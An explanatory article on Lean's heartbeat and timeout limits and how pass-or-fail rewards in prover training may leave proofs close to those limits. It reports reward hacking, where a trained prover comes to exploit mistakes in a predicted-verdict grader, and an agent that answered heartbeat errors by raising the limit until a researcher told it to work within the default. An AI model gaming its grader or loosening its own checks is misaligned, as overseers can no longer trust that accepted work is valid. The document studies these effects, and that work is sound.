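# Machine-generated Lean proofs that pass close to heartbeat and timeout limits

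## Lean's heartbeat limit and the timeout around it

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it as code, and Lean checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians later built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that most mathematical work in Lean imports. AI companies and academic groups train language models to write Lean proofs, largely because Lean can check the proofs without a human reader.

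Some attempted proofs would run forever, so Lean stops work on a declaration (a single theorem, lemma or definition) after a fixed number of heartbeats, its unit of computational work. People who run Lean automatically on thousands of generated proofs usually add a second limit, in seconds. An unchanged proof that fits just inside both limits one day can fail on another.

### From a written proof to a reward

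A very short Lean theorem looks like this:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  omega
```

The first line states the theorem. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are instructions for building a proof, and `omega` is a tactic that searches for proofs in whole-number arithmetic. Lean parses the text and then elaborates it. According to *Elaboration and Compilation* in The Lean Language Reference, elaboration translates what the user wrote into Lean's much simpler core language, and the tactics run during this stage. The result is a proof term, which spells out every step of the argument and is often far longer than the one word that produced it. The kernel, a small type checker, then checks the proof term and accepts or rejects it. The Lean Language Reference notes that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system. Lean processes a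 file this way one command at a time, and each command can use what earlier ones established.

An AI prover's proofs are checked by a grader, a program that runs Lean on each submission. In reinforcement learning, the model samples many attempts at the same theorem, called rollouts. In the simplest scheme, the grader gives a rollout a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, so a correct proof that runs out of heartbeats gets the same reward as a wrong one. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then scores each rollout by subtracting the mean reward for that theorem's rollouts and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing proof scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The training step makes text like the passing proofs more likely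 and text like the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the theorem provides no training signal.

### What a heartbeat counts

Dorais (2021) asked in *Heartbeats*, on the Lean community's chat server, what the unit measured, and de Moura answered that it is the number of small object allocations, in thousands. The Lean Language Reference's *Timing* also defines the heartbeat count as the number of "small" memory allocations that a thread (one strand of a running program) has performed, but does not count them in thousands. Elaboration constantly creates small objects because every piece of every expression is one, so the count follows the amount of symbolic work fairly closely.

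Heartbeats mostly count memory allocations, but comparisons between expressions also raise the count. The Lean developer Kyle Miller noted this when describing the counter inside Lean's memory manager, in a discussion that Morrison started in 2023, *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*. Lean code can also adjust the counter directly. According to the reference, this can be used to add weight to code that avoids allocation or to correct the count after Lean resumes from a saved state.

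Lean's documentation of its heartbeat functions warns that the internal count is 1,000 times the user-facing number, so one heartbeat in an error message or a setting stands for 1,000 small allocations. The maxHeartbeats option, which caps the count, uses the user-facing unit. *Options*, a list of Lean and Mathlib settings, gives the default as 200,000, or 200 million small allocations. A value of 0 means no limit.

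Mathlib's documentation of #count_heartbeats, a tool that prints how many heartbeats a command has used, gives a count of around 51 for a proof of 42 = 6 × 7. Other short proofs can use far more. In *count_heartbeats bug?*, Commelin (2024) posted two proofs of one geometry lemma that differ only in how the last line calls an earlier theorem. The first calls the theorem by its full name and passes it a hypothesis, while the second uses Lean's dot notation on the hypothesis. Few readers would guess from the text which proof uses more heartbeats, but the first uses 146,454, which is 73% of the default limit, and the second uses 762.

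Heartbeats do not measure memory use either. A user in the thread Dorais began proposed budgeting 10 kilobytes of memory per heartbeat, and de Moura replied that this rule can allow either too much memory or too little. A loop that allocates and frees small objects uses many heartbeats but little memory, while a program that creates a few very large arrays uses few heartbeats but a lot of memory.

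Lean also limits each type-class search within a declaration. Type-class search is the procedure by which Lean works out, for instance, that the integers form a ring and that theorems about rings therefore apply to them. The limit, synthInstance.maxHeartbeats, is 20,000 by default, according to *Options*. A declaration can thus fail with most of its 200,000 heartbeats unused because a single search exceeded its limit. In the thread *what are heartbeats?*, which Protzenko opened in 2023, Tomas Skrivan gave the example of a rule that a property holds of a number n if it holds of n + 1. To establish the property for 0, Lean tries to establish it for 1, then for 2, and would continue forever without a limit.

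### Where the count starts, and what it covers

De Moura told Dorais that the counter resets before each command, and listed `def`, `inductive`, `theorem` and `#check` as examples of commands. Miller wrote two years later that the counter only ever goes up. Both descriptions work in practice, because Lean does not need to set the counter back to zero. It stores the reading at the start as a value named initHeartbeats, and compares the difference with the limit:

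(current count − initHeartbeats) ÷ 1,000 ≤ maxHeartbeats

The limit applies to each declaration, not to the whole file. A file of thirty lemmas that use 150,000 heartbeats each stays within the limit, though it uses 4.5 million in all. Splitting a long proof into separate lemmas therefore helps, as de Moura confirmed when Dorais asked, but intermediate steps inside one theorem share that theorem's limit. Programs that call Lean's internals directly have to record the starting heartbeat count themselves. If a program leaves this value at zero, the heartbeats the thread has already used count toward the proof's limit, and can exhaust it before the proof begins.

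The heartbeat limit also applies to the kernel. Lean's function for adding a checked declaration, `addDecl`, passes the current maxHeartbeats value to the kernel along with the declaration. A proof can therefore elaborate successfully and still fail with a timeout error that names the kernel. The two stages may be counted separately, because each thread has its own counter and Lean's documentation of its core module mentions kernel checks that run in the background and continue after the main elaboration thread finishes. Baanen (2022), in *Timeout in the kernel*, traced such a failure in Lean 3, the previous version of the language. Elaboration had finished in under half a second. The timeout came from an equality test deep inside the kernel, which ran in a new thread and so started with a fresh count.

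Lean compares the heartbeat count with the limit only when the running code calls a particular check, so code that seldom calls it can run well past the limit. When Aniva (2024) asked how to run a Lean computation under a time limit, the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich answered that maxHeartbeats would work, provided the code calls the check often enough. Some expensive operations also add little to the count because they allocate few small objects. For example, computing a power with an enormous exponent may produce one gigantic number and few small objects. Lean has a separate option that by default blocks the evaluation of exponents above 256.

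### Changing the limit

The command set_option changes an option from within the file. With the word `in` after it, the change covers one declaration:

```
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in
theorem slow_one : ... := by ...
```

Daniel Weber recommended this form when Kocsis (2024), in *A question about Lean*, described a proof with many nested cases that exceeded the default limit. Weber thought the limit was mostly meant to stop proofs stuck in very long loops and to encourage people to split slow theorems.

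Without `in`, the new limit applies until the current section or namespace ends, as Michael Rothgang explained to Ada Weird (2025), or for the rest of the file if the line is outside any section. Buzzard (2023), in *set_option maxHeartbeats with no "in"*, suspected that some lines in Mathlib had raised the limit for whole files by accident, and Damiano Testa found seven lines of this form. When Testa restricted each to the next declaration, a theorem nearly two hundred lines further down one of the files timed out because it had needed the limit raised for a different theorem. Mathlib now has an automatic style check that warns against the form without `in`, as Nick_adfor (2025) discovered in *What happened to `set_option maxHeartbeats` in v4.25.0?*, but the warning does not stop Lean from accepting the file.

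Users can also set the limit on the command line with `-D maxHeartbeats=1000000`. These settings do not always have the expected effect. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) reports setting the limit to a million on the command line and a billion at the top of the file, and still getting an error that gave the limit as 200,000. Other users guessed that a setting had lapsed at the end of a section or that Lean divides the limit internally, but nobody established the cause.

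That error, which most Lean users come to know, reads:

```
(deterministic) timeout at `whnf`, maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached
```

A note below the error message gives the `set_option` command for changing the limit. The word after "at" names the procedure that was running when Lean reached the limit. Here it is `whnf`, which simplifies an expression until its outermost form is visible. Another common one is `isDefEq`, which tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The named procedure may not be the one that used most of the heartbeats.

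### The limit in seconds

A wall-clock timeout is a limit on elapsed time, imposed by the program that runs Lean. The grader starts a clock and kills the Lean process if it hasn't returned a verdict when the time is up. (Lean has a command-line option called `timeout`, but Miller took it to limit another internal count, not seconds.) The heartbeat limit doesn't bound the total computation in a file, because it applies to each declaration separately, and a proof can turn it off by setting it to 0. A wall-clock timeout covers both cases, as well as code that rarely checks its heartbeat count.

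However, the clock also counts time unrelated to the proof. Before Lean reaches the first theorem, it has to load the compiled files of every library the proof imports and run their start-up code, which is a lot of work for Mathlib. If the grader starts its clock when it launches Lean, this work counts toward the timeout but not toward the heartbeat limit. The same is true of time the process spends waiting while other proofs use the processor.

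| What differs between two runs | Heartbeat limit | Wall-clock timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | Largely unaffected: the work is the same | Affected |
| Load from other programs | Largely unaffected | Affected |
| Cold start (Lean and its libraries not yet loaded) | Unaffected: the declaration's count has not begun | Affected if the clock is already running |
| Changes to Mathlib | Affected | Affected |
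| Lean version | Affected | Affected |

The first two rows include "largely" because the reference describes timeouts only as "more deterministic" across hardware. Lean may split elaboration over several threads, each with its own counter. In an editor, Lean also reuses results from before the last edit and restores the heartbeats they used, a figure the core module's documentation calls an approximation. Users sometimes get different outcomes from the same code. Macbeth (2023), in *timeouts*, repeatedly hit a heartbeat timeout on opening one Mathlib file in an editor. Morrison followed the same steps on another machine and could not reproduce it, and the automatic build of the same code appeared to succeed. Nobody found the cause, and some suspected a local editor setting, so the episode is weak evidence about hardware. It does show that code may behave differently in an editor than in a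 command-line run.

In the last two rows, the heartbeat count changes as readily as the elapsed time. Many tactics search the library. For example, `simp`, which rewrites expressions, tries the rewriting rules that Mathlib has marked for it, and type-class search tries the known instances. Adding a rule or an instance to the library may therefore lengthen or shorten the search in an old proof. Floris van Doorn told Protzenko in February 2023 that a Mathlib update from the previous four hours might bring an efficiency gain of about 30%.

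A new version of Lean changes the tactics themselves. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, include a faster internal step for `grind`, a general-purpose search tactic. The old step had been a major bottleneck in Mathlib. The release also made Lean stricter by default about when two types count as equal, so a tactic may no longer apply a lemma it used before. It also removed one reason a proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The kernel stops when its calls nest too deeply, and the permitted depth used to depend on how much memory the platform and the build of Lean set aside for nested calls. It now depends on an ordinary Lean option, maxRecDepth, which a file can raise with set_option just as it can raise maxHeartbeats.

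## Why a pass-or-fail limit can leave proofs close to it: the theoretical argument

A proof that takes 59 seconds passes a 60-second timeout, just as a proof that takes one second does. Under Lean's default heartbeat limit, a proof that uses 199,000 heartbeats passes, and so does one that uses 2,000. These proofs differ in their margin, which is the limit divided by what the proof uses. A 50-second proof under a 60-second timeout has a margin of 1.2, so the limit is 20% more than the proof uses. A near-limit proof has a margin barely above 1.

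Near-limit proofs could enter a collection of accepted proofs through selection, learning or deliberate adjustment. In selection, a model writes proofs that need varying amounts of computation, the grader rejects those above the limit, and some of the rest happen to fall just below it. In learning, training on the grader's pass-or-fail results changes the model so that its proofs shift towards what the limit allows. In deliberate adjustment, an agent that can run Lean checks how much computation a proof used and edits the proof until it fits. Selection requires only a limit and variation in how much computation proofs need. Learning and adjustment are stronger claims, and a list of near-limit proofs can't establish either by itself.

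### What the reward leaves out

When the reward is 1 or 0 and a fraction p of a theorem's rollouts pass, the GRPO score reduces to two numbers, which Li, Lan and Qi (2026) derive in *When Right Meets Wrong*:

score of a pass = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

score of a failure = −√(p ÷ (1 − p))

In a group of eight rollouts where four pass, p is 0.5, so every pass scores +1 and every failure scores −1. Suppose the four passing proofs took 1, 9, 30 and 59 seconds. All four get +1, however long they took. GRPO also gives every token of a rollout the same score, so the slow tactic in the 59-second proof gets as much credit as anything in the one-second proof. If one of the four failures was a valid proof that needed 61 seconds, it still gets −1, the same as a proof with a false step.

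Variants of the method also leave running time out of the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors made by automatic graders, describes one called Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The passes would then score +0.5 and the failures −0.5. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds rewards for single tactics, which do not depend on how long each tactic ran. Every tactic in a passing proof gets 1. In a failing proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1.

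Among passing proofs, standard GRPO favours short ones. It averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a token in a 200-token proof carries ten times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token proof. But a short proof can still be slow to check, because one word can start a long search. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and its compilation time.

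A designer could penalize the time a proof takes. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) does so for Tamarin, a tool that analyses security protocols. The penalty for each step of the proof search grows with the time Tamarin takes over it, and a step that succeeds only under an extended timeout incurs a further fixed penalty. In GRPO, a time penalty can cause a problem because it adds a component to the reward. *GDEPO* (2026), which lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 among the provers trained with GRPO, points out that a reward with several components can give a correct proof a negative score. Practitioners often use pass-or-fail alone to avoid this.

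Even a tiny penalty for slowness can have a large effect. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, seven of them quickly for a reward of 1, and one slowly for a reward of 0.99. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the slow proof scores −2.65 and the others +0.38. A penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.01 would give the same scores, because the division cancels its size. Someone who wants fast proofs may welcome this, but it strongly discourages the model from writing a correct proof, which is a problem if the goal is to prove more theorems.

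### A recorded pass and the next run

A pass-or-fail limit selects among proofs that need different amounts of computation to check, and provers trained on pass-or-fail rewards probably produce a wide spread. Lu and colleagues observe that because the reward targets correctness, models are insensitive to redundant steps and to heavy automation where a simple step would do. Such a reward doesn't favor a 4-second proof over a 40-second one if both pass. With a wide spread, some proofs will finish just under the limit wherever the grader sets it.

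With a wall-clock timeout the boundary is also blurred, because the same proof takes a different time on every run. Piotrowski (2025), in *measuring proof efficiency*, complained of substantial variance across runs in Lean's profiled times, though without giving a figure. The numbers that follow are illustrative arithmetic, with an assumed noise of 5%. Each run takes the proof's median time multiplied by a random factor, and the logarithm of that factor follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05. (This is lognormal noise. About two runs in three fall within 5% of the median.) Under a 60-second limit, a proof with a median of m seconds passes with probability

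Φ(ln(60 ÷ m) ÷ 0.05)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For m = 57, ln(60 ÷ 57) is 0.0513. Dividing by 0.05 gives 1.03, and Φ(1.03) is about 0.85.

| Median time | Margin | Chance of passing one run | Same, on a machine 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 1.20 | over 99.9% | about 96% |
| 57 s | 1.05 | about 85% | about 19% |
| 63 s | 0.95 | about 16% | about 0.2% |

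With a 10% slowdown, the 50-second proof passes about four fewer times in every hundred runs. The 57-second proof, which looked fairly dependable on the original machine, loses most of its passes.

The 63-second proof is over the limit and fails five runs in six. If a pipeline submits it eight times, the chance that all eight runs fail is 0.835 to the eighth power, or about 24%, so at least one run passes about 76% of the time. After a pass, the pipeline files the proof as verified, but its chance of passing the next run is still 16%. The same is true if the pipeline submits eight different valid proofs that each have a median of 63 seconds. It keeps one that happened to run fast, and that proof is no more likely than before to pass its next run.

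The same problem affects a collection of proofs. If the pipeline submits equal numbers of 57-second and 63-second proofs once each and keeps those that pass, about 74% of the kept proofs would pass a second run. If it submits each proof up to eight times and keeps any that pass at least once, it keeps nearly all the 57-second proofs but also three-quarters of the 63-second ones. The share that would pass again then falls to about 55%, although every kept proof has a recorded pass in both cases.

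These figures assume the runs are independent. If eight runs share one overloaded machine, they tend to be slow together, and the extra submissions add less. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grader failures within groups of eight rollouts. That figure comes from checkers of final answers and may partly reflect problem difficulty, but it is a reason to treat 76% as the high end.

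When the limit is set in heartbeats, retrying an unchanged proof has almost no effect, since a proof that uses 210,000 heartbeats will use about 210,000 the next time. Sampling different proofs can still produce one that passes close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 200,000 heartbeats and a model samples eight proofs, one of which uses 195,000 while the rest use more than 200,000. Only the near-limit proof passes and is kept, even though nothing steered the model toward the limit.

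A researcher could test whether selection is the whole explanation by sampling many proofs from a model with fixed weights, checking them all under a much longer limit, and recording how long each one takes. If selection is enough, the times of proofs accepted under a 60-second limit should look like the full distribution cut off at 60, slightly blurred by noise, with no pile-up below the cut. If the full set's times were spread evenly from 0 to 120 seconds, 5% of the accepted proofs would fall between 57 and 60 seconds, because those 3 seconds are 5% of the accepted range.

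### What training could teach

Gupta and Joshi separate a grader's random errors, which do not depend on what the model wrote, from its systematic errors, which do. They point out that training can teach the model to provoke or prevent only the systematic errors. A timeout on a valid proof is partly systematic and partly random. Checking time depends on the proof's text, so training can teach a model to write fewer 90-second proofs, but it also depends on the machine's load at that moment, which no choice of tactics can change. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) found that timeouts caused valid proofs to go unrewarded.

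This pressure moves proofs from above the limit to below it. It does not draw fast proofs up towards the limit, because a 59-second proof gets the same reward as a one-second proof. Training can do that only if proofs that use more computation have some advantage, most obviously a better chance of being valid. For example, a model might write twenty precise steps, any of which could be wrong, or it might use a search tactic such as `grind` on the whole goal, with a long list of lemmas. The search takes longer but tolerates more mistakes. Where using more computation makes a proof more likely to be valid, the expected reward rises with computation until the timeouts begin, and training should favour proofs near that point.

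How close the best running time is to the limit depends on the noise. Suppose, again only for illustration, that doubling a proof's median time raises its chance of being valid by 15%. With an exact counter, the best heartbeat count is the limit itself, because more search keeps helping all the way up to it. Under a 60-second timeout with 5% noise, the best median time is about 52 seconds, a margin of 1.15. Above 52 seconds, a longer median time loses more valid proofs to timeouts than it adds.

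With a wall-clock timeout, a binary reward ignores margin within a single run but favours some margin on average, because timing noise makes proofs close to the limit fail more often. Cutting a proof's median time from 57 seconds to 56 raises its pass rate from 85% to 92%. Cutting it from 50 to 49 adds only about 0.01 percentage points, too little to have a noticeable effect on training.

Timing noise makes training favor proofs that finish below the limit, but only by enough to cover the noise on the training machine. In this example, a proof with a median of 53.4 seconds passes 99% of the time, so further training can barely raise its pass rate. On a machine 10% slower, the same proof passes about 66% of the time.

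A further weakness is that GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. If a quarter of the rollouts on a hard theorem pass, a style of proof that passes 85% of the time is far above average, and training will make it more common even if it runs for 57 seconds. The penalty for its occasional timeouts matters only once the group contains many proofs that pass more reliably. On hard theorems, timing noise may therefore do the least to keep proofs away from the limit.

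Random variation in heartbeat counts does almost nothing to discourage proofs close to the limit. In *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices*, Cheng (2026) measured the same 60 reference proofs on two machines, with parallel elaboration turned off, and no count differed by more than 0.09%. That is 180 heartbeats at the default limit of 200,000. A proof that uses 199,000 would pass every time, so training has no reason to prefer one that uses 150,000.

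Heartbeat counts can vary slightly. Reichert (2025) reports in *mathlib test build fails (8 instead of 7 heartbeats)* that adding two unused constructs to Lean broke a test that expected a trivial proof to use 7 heartbeats, because the proof now used 8. Sebastian Ullrich replied that tests of exact counts break regularly and that people should avoid them. Mathlib has a command that repeats a count ten times and prints the range, and the documentation's example shows a minimum of 7 and a maximum of 8. Although one heartbeat is a large fraction of 7, a variation of one in 200,000 is far too small to teach a model caution. Reichert's case also involved a change to Lean itself, which would not happen in a training run that keeps one installation throughout.

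This argument assumes that the policy can control how much computation its proofs take, which is doubtful. A model that writes a whole proof at once can't measure time or heartbeats as it writes, and the text of a proof is a poor guide to either. Commelin's two nearly identical proofs, for example, differed almost 200-fold in heartbeats. A model could plausibly learn that some tactics are generally slow, but learning to finish at 95% of the limit would take much finer control.

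The length of models' answers offers a loose parallel. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) gave a Qwen model room for 16,000 tokens and found that it finished within them 99.17% of the time and almost never wrote more when allowed to. The paper takes this as a sign of the length budget used in training, which developers usually keep private. If so, a training limit can still affect a model's behaviour long after training ends. But the training budget is itself a guess based on the lengths, and a model can track the length of its output far more easily than the computation needed to check it. Answers can also stay under a limit without clustering near it. Kim and Yun, who trained under several timeouts, suggest that shorter limits bias a model towards shorter and more efficient proofs, which would move proofs away from the limit.

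Evidence for learning would have to come from training runs. A researcher could train two copies of one model in the same way, except with a 60-second limit for one and a 120-second limit for the other, then check their proofs of the same theorems on the same machine under a generous limit. If the limit affects what they learn, the two copies should have different distributions of checking time. The theorems have to match because a better prover solves harder ones, whose proofs may take longer for reasons unrelated to the limit. If the copy with the 60-second limit produced fewer proofs over 60 seconds than the other, that would show it had learned to avoid timeouts. Only a rise in the number of proofs just below 60 seconds in one copy, and just below 120 in the other, would show that the model had learned to use up the time allowed.

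### Agents that can read the counter

An agent can measure how many heartbeats a proof uses, so it doesn't need to learn this from rewards. Lean has functions that return the heartbeats remaining and the percentage already used, and Mathlib has a command that counts the total for any declaration. The agent can check a proof, read the count, change a tactic and check again.

Agents are already good at reducing a proof's heartbeats when asked to. In the Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition to improve existing Lean proofs, the score rewards fewer tokens, fewer heartbeats and compatibility with several Lean versions. Cheng's entry measures each candidate back to back with the proof it would replace. It compares the candidate's higher heartbeat reading with the current proof's lower one, and ignores reductions of less than 3 heartbeats because repeated readings vary by about that much. It reduced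 heartbeats by an average of 82% over the 60 problems. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026) won the track for open models with a similar rule, described in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*. Their system keeps a rewrite only if it improves the score and Lean accepts it on every required version.

These agents moved away from the heartbeat limit because the Arena's score keeps rising as the heartbeat count falls. The effect of each heartbeat on the score varies by problem. On one problem, Cheng's entry could use 16,013 more heartbeats to save a single token and keep the same score, while on another it could use only 1.4. Under a pass-or-fail limit, heartbeats don't affect the result until the proof reaches the limit, so an agent with the same skill has no reason to keep reducing them once the error message disappears.

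Ilin and Nugent (2026) describe such a case in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, formalise a theorem of Grothendieck's in Lean. The agent at first responded to heartbeat errors by raising the limit. One of the two researchers then told it to keep optimising until the whole project compiled at the default limit. Removing the raised limits increased the number of gaps in the proofs from 3 to 24, which the agent closed by storing the results of repeated type-class searches and splitting large proofs into named lemmas. The agent was deliberately adjusting proofs to a limit, in the sense that the limit was its stated target. This need not leave proofs close to the limit, since a declaration that uses 20,000 heartbeats satisfies the instruction as fully as one that uses 199,000.

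A log would be direct evidence of adjustment if it showed an agent reading a heartbeat count over the limit, editing the proof, reading a count just under the limit and stopping. If agents adjust this way, the counts across many proofs should bunch below the limit, and the bunching should disappear when the researcher removes the agent's access to the counter and the error messages. The bunching should also move when the limit moves, even within a single session with no training in between, which would rule out learning as the cause.

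### Splitting a proof without reducing the work

The remedy that Ilin and Nugent's agent used exposes a gap between what the limit covers, which is a single declaration, and what a proof costs in all. Suppose one theorem uses 300,000 heartbeats and so fails at the default of 200,000. An agent moves the first half of the argument into a lemma:

```
theorem first_half ... := by ...    -- 150,000 heartbeats
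theorem main_result ... := by ...   -- 150,000 heartbeats, uses first_half
```

Both declarations now pass with a margin of 1.33, but Lean still does 300,000 heartbeats of work in total. It may do slightly more, because it also has to elaborate the lemma's statement and the line that applies it. Splitting the proof therefore doesn't help if the grader's timeout covers the whole file. If the original took close to 60 seconds, the split version does too.

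An uneven split of 199,000 and 101,000 also passes, and an agent that moves steps out of the theorem one at a time until the error goes away may well stop there. It would have turned a proof that always fails into one that passes with a margin of 1.005 but fails after the next small change to Mathlib.

Splitting a proof can also save computation. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that split a proof into smaller lemmas when its proof term grows too large for the default limit. In one case, the proof's own count fell from 1,600,000 heartbeats to 250,000. The lower count excludes the heartbeats used by the new lemmas, so the total saving could be anywhere from most of the difference to nothing. The split proof is also still a quarter above the default limit, so it needs either another lemma or a higher limit.

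## Training experiments that changed the time limit or penalised time

Two groups have trained copies of one Lean prover under different wall-clock timeouts and compared how many theorems the copies could prove. Kim and Yun were choosing a timeout for their other experiments, and Milikic and colleagues wanted to make training faster; neither group was studying near-limit proofs. Their results seem to conflict. Kim and Yun did best with a limit of 15 seconds and sometimes did worse with 30, while Milikic and colleagues got a weaker prover when they cut the limit from 60 seconds to 13.

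### Shorter limits in Lean training

Kim and Yun started from STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, and had it write each proof without reasoning in ordinary language first. They trained it on 10,000 examples with four rollouts each, using their combination of pass-or-fail and single-tactic rewards, and repeated the training with timeouts of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Their published training prompt sets maxHeartbeats to 0, so only the timeout could stop a slow proof. They tested each version on miniF2F (competition-style problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate exercises).

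The 5-second limit gave the worst results. Kim and Yun explain that even fairly simple proofs often ran past five seconds, so too few passed for the model to learn from. Limits of 10 to 30 seconds did much better, and 15 seconds gave the best overall balance. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Apart from timing noise, a 30-second limit accepts every proof that a 15-second limit accepts and some others, so the extra proofs either taught the model nothing useful or did some harm.

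Kim and Yun suggest that a short limit helps by discarding overly complex proofs, so that the model learns to write concise ones, which generalise better to new problems. They plot the longest response seen during training under each limit, but response length can't settle the question. The longest response is a single extreme value, the setup capped every response at 1,024 tokens, and a proof's length is not its checking time. They describe the average proof length as stable in their main runs, which all used the 15-second limit. A steady push towards concise proofs would probably have lowered that average, but those runs compared reward schemes, not limits.

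Chance could also explain the 15-second limit's advantage over the 30-second limit. With the 15-second limit, training raised the share of miniF2F test problems solved within 64 attempts from 56.7% to 59.2%, but the share solved on ProofNet did not improve. Kim and Yun report standard deviations as high as one percentage point in some settings. When training as a whole adds so little, confirming a small difference between two timeouts would take several training runs, and they report no repeats with other random seeds.

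Milikic and colleagues worked on a larger scale, training an 8-billion-parameter prover for one pass through about 21,800 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and up to 30,720 tokens per response. Each training step produced 1,024 candidate proofs, which 64 copies of Lean running in parallel then checked. With a 60-second limit per proof, checking took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step. They chose 13 seconds for the shorter limit because it cut checking to 90 seconds, the time their own faster method needed.

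The table gives their results on all 488 miniF2F problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems the prover solves with one attempt, and pass@32 is the percentage it solves at least once in 32 attempts. The last row shows the faster method, which combines Lean's verdicts with predicted ones.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
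| Lean only, 60 s limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean only, 13 s limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Hybrid rewards | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |

All these tests used a limit of 180 seconds. The copy trained with a 13-second limit scored lower than the copy trained with a 60-second limit because it had become a weaker prover, not because the test cut its proofs off early. If it had also learned to write faster proofs, that didn't raise its score.

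The 13-second copy's pass@32 also ended below the starting point, by about 15 problems out of 488, compared with about 7 for the 60-second copy. GRPO often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@32, because it concentrates the model on the kinds of proof that already succeed most often. The shorter limit seems to have made this narrowing worse. Perhaps some problems need slow proofs, and training with a 13-second limit taught the model not to write them. Milikic and colleagues do not list the lost problems or say how long the earlier proofs of them took, so this explanation is a guess.

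Each Lean-only result comes from a single training run. The reported standard deviations, between 0.6 and 1.1 points for these two copies, cover only repeated tests of the same trained model. Only a second hybrid run with a new seed directly indicates how much results vary between training runs. It reached 62.7% and 72.1%, within half a point of the original on both measures. If Lean-only training varies as little, the 2.6-point gap in pass@1 is probably real. The 1.6-point gap in pass@32 is less certain.

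The comparison also holds training steps fixed rather than training time. One pass took an estimated 50 hours with the 60-second limit and 34 hours with the 13-second limit. In 50 hours, the 13-second run could have completed nearly 50% more steps, and nobody tested whether that would have closed the gap.

A short limit saves this much time only where the rest of the system waits for the slowest checks. When Milikic and colleagues cut the limit by a factor of 4.6, checking time fell by a factor of 4.7, but in a separate test, going from 64 workers to 96 raised throughput by less than 1%. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a system for programs written in the verification language Dafny or checked with Nagini, a verifier for Python, in which the verifier runs while the model is still generating. Lowering the verifier's timeout does not shorten a training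 step there, so a team with that arrangement has little reason to choose a tight limit.

### Predicting the verdicts Lean has not returned

The hybrid method predicts the missing verdicts on GPUs that would otherwise be idle while Lean runs. Once the prover has written its 1,024 proofs, a classifier replaces it on the GPUs and estimates the probability that Lean would accept each proof. Proofs with a probability below 0.5 count as rejected. For the others, a second model writes out the proof again and inserts the predicted Lean goals and error messages. The proof also counts as rejected if this model predicts an error or its copy ends early.

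Lean checks the same proofs in the meantime, with a 60-second limit for each. When the GPUs finish, after 90 seconds on average, the system keeps the verdicts Lean has already returned, for about 43% of the proofs. It uses the predictions for nearly all the rest and cancels the unfinished checks. A few proofs get no credit regardless of the predictions because they fail simple tests, such as whether they contain any Lean code.

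This loosens the link between reward and checking time, since a valid proof that needs 70 seconds can still earn the full reward if both models accept it. Scoring took the same 90 seconds in the hybrid run as in the 13-second run, but the hybrid run finished 2.4 points higher on pass@1, so leaving valid proofs unrewarded probably hurt the 13-second run.

The predictions introduce another kind of error. When Milikic and colleagues checked them against Lean, the two-model evaluator had correctly judged 87.9% of rollouts at step 25 and 81.9% at step 125. The share of invalid proofs it accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. With the classifier alone and a stricter threshold, that share doubled from 37.0% to 74.1% over the same period. The researchers consider the decline of the weaker evaluators consistent with reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in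 its grader.

This is evidence that a prover can adapt to a systematic weakness in its grader within a few hundred training steps. It may not adapt as precisely to a timeout, because it has far more control over the text of a proof than over how long the proof takes to check.

### What a timeout earns

The two groups also gave timeouts different rewards. Milikic and colleagues list a penalty of 0.02 for a verification timeout among the settings shared by their three main runs. If the training code subtracts the penalty before GRPO compares the rollouts, a timed-out proof gets a reward of −0.02 and a wrong proof gets 0.

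The difference between the scores for a timeout and a wrong proof usually matters little. If one of eight rollouts passes, one times out and six are wrong, the timeout scores −0.43 and each wrong proof −0.37. But if none passes, one times out and seven are wrong, the timeout scores −2.65 and each wrong proof +0.38. Without the penalty, all eight would score zero and the theorem would have no effect on training. With the penalty, the theorem trains the model to write proofs that Lean rejects quickly. The timed-out proof may even be the only correct one, since Milikic and colleagues later re-checked a sample of timeouts and found that more than half of those they could resolve were valid.

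About 3.5% of the rollouts in that sample had timed out under the 60-second limit. More of the same proofs would have timed out under a 13-second limit, though the researchers do not report the share. The penalty would also have been the only signal on more theorems.

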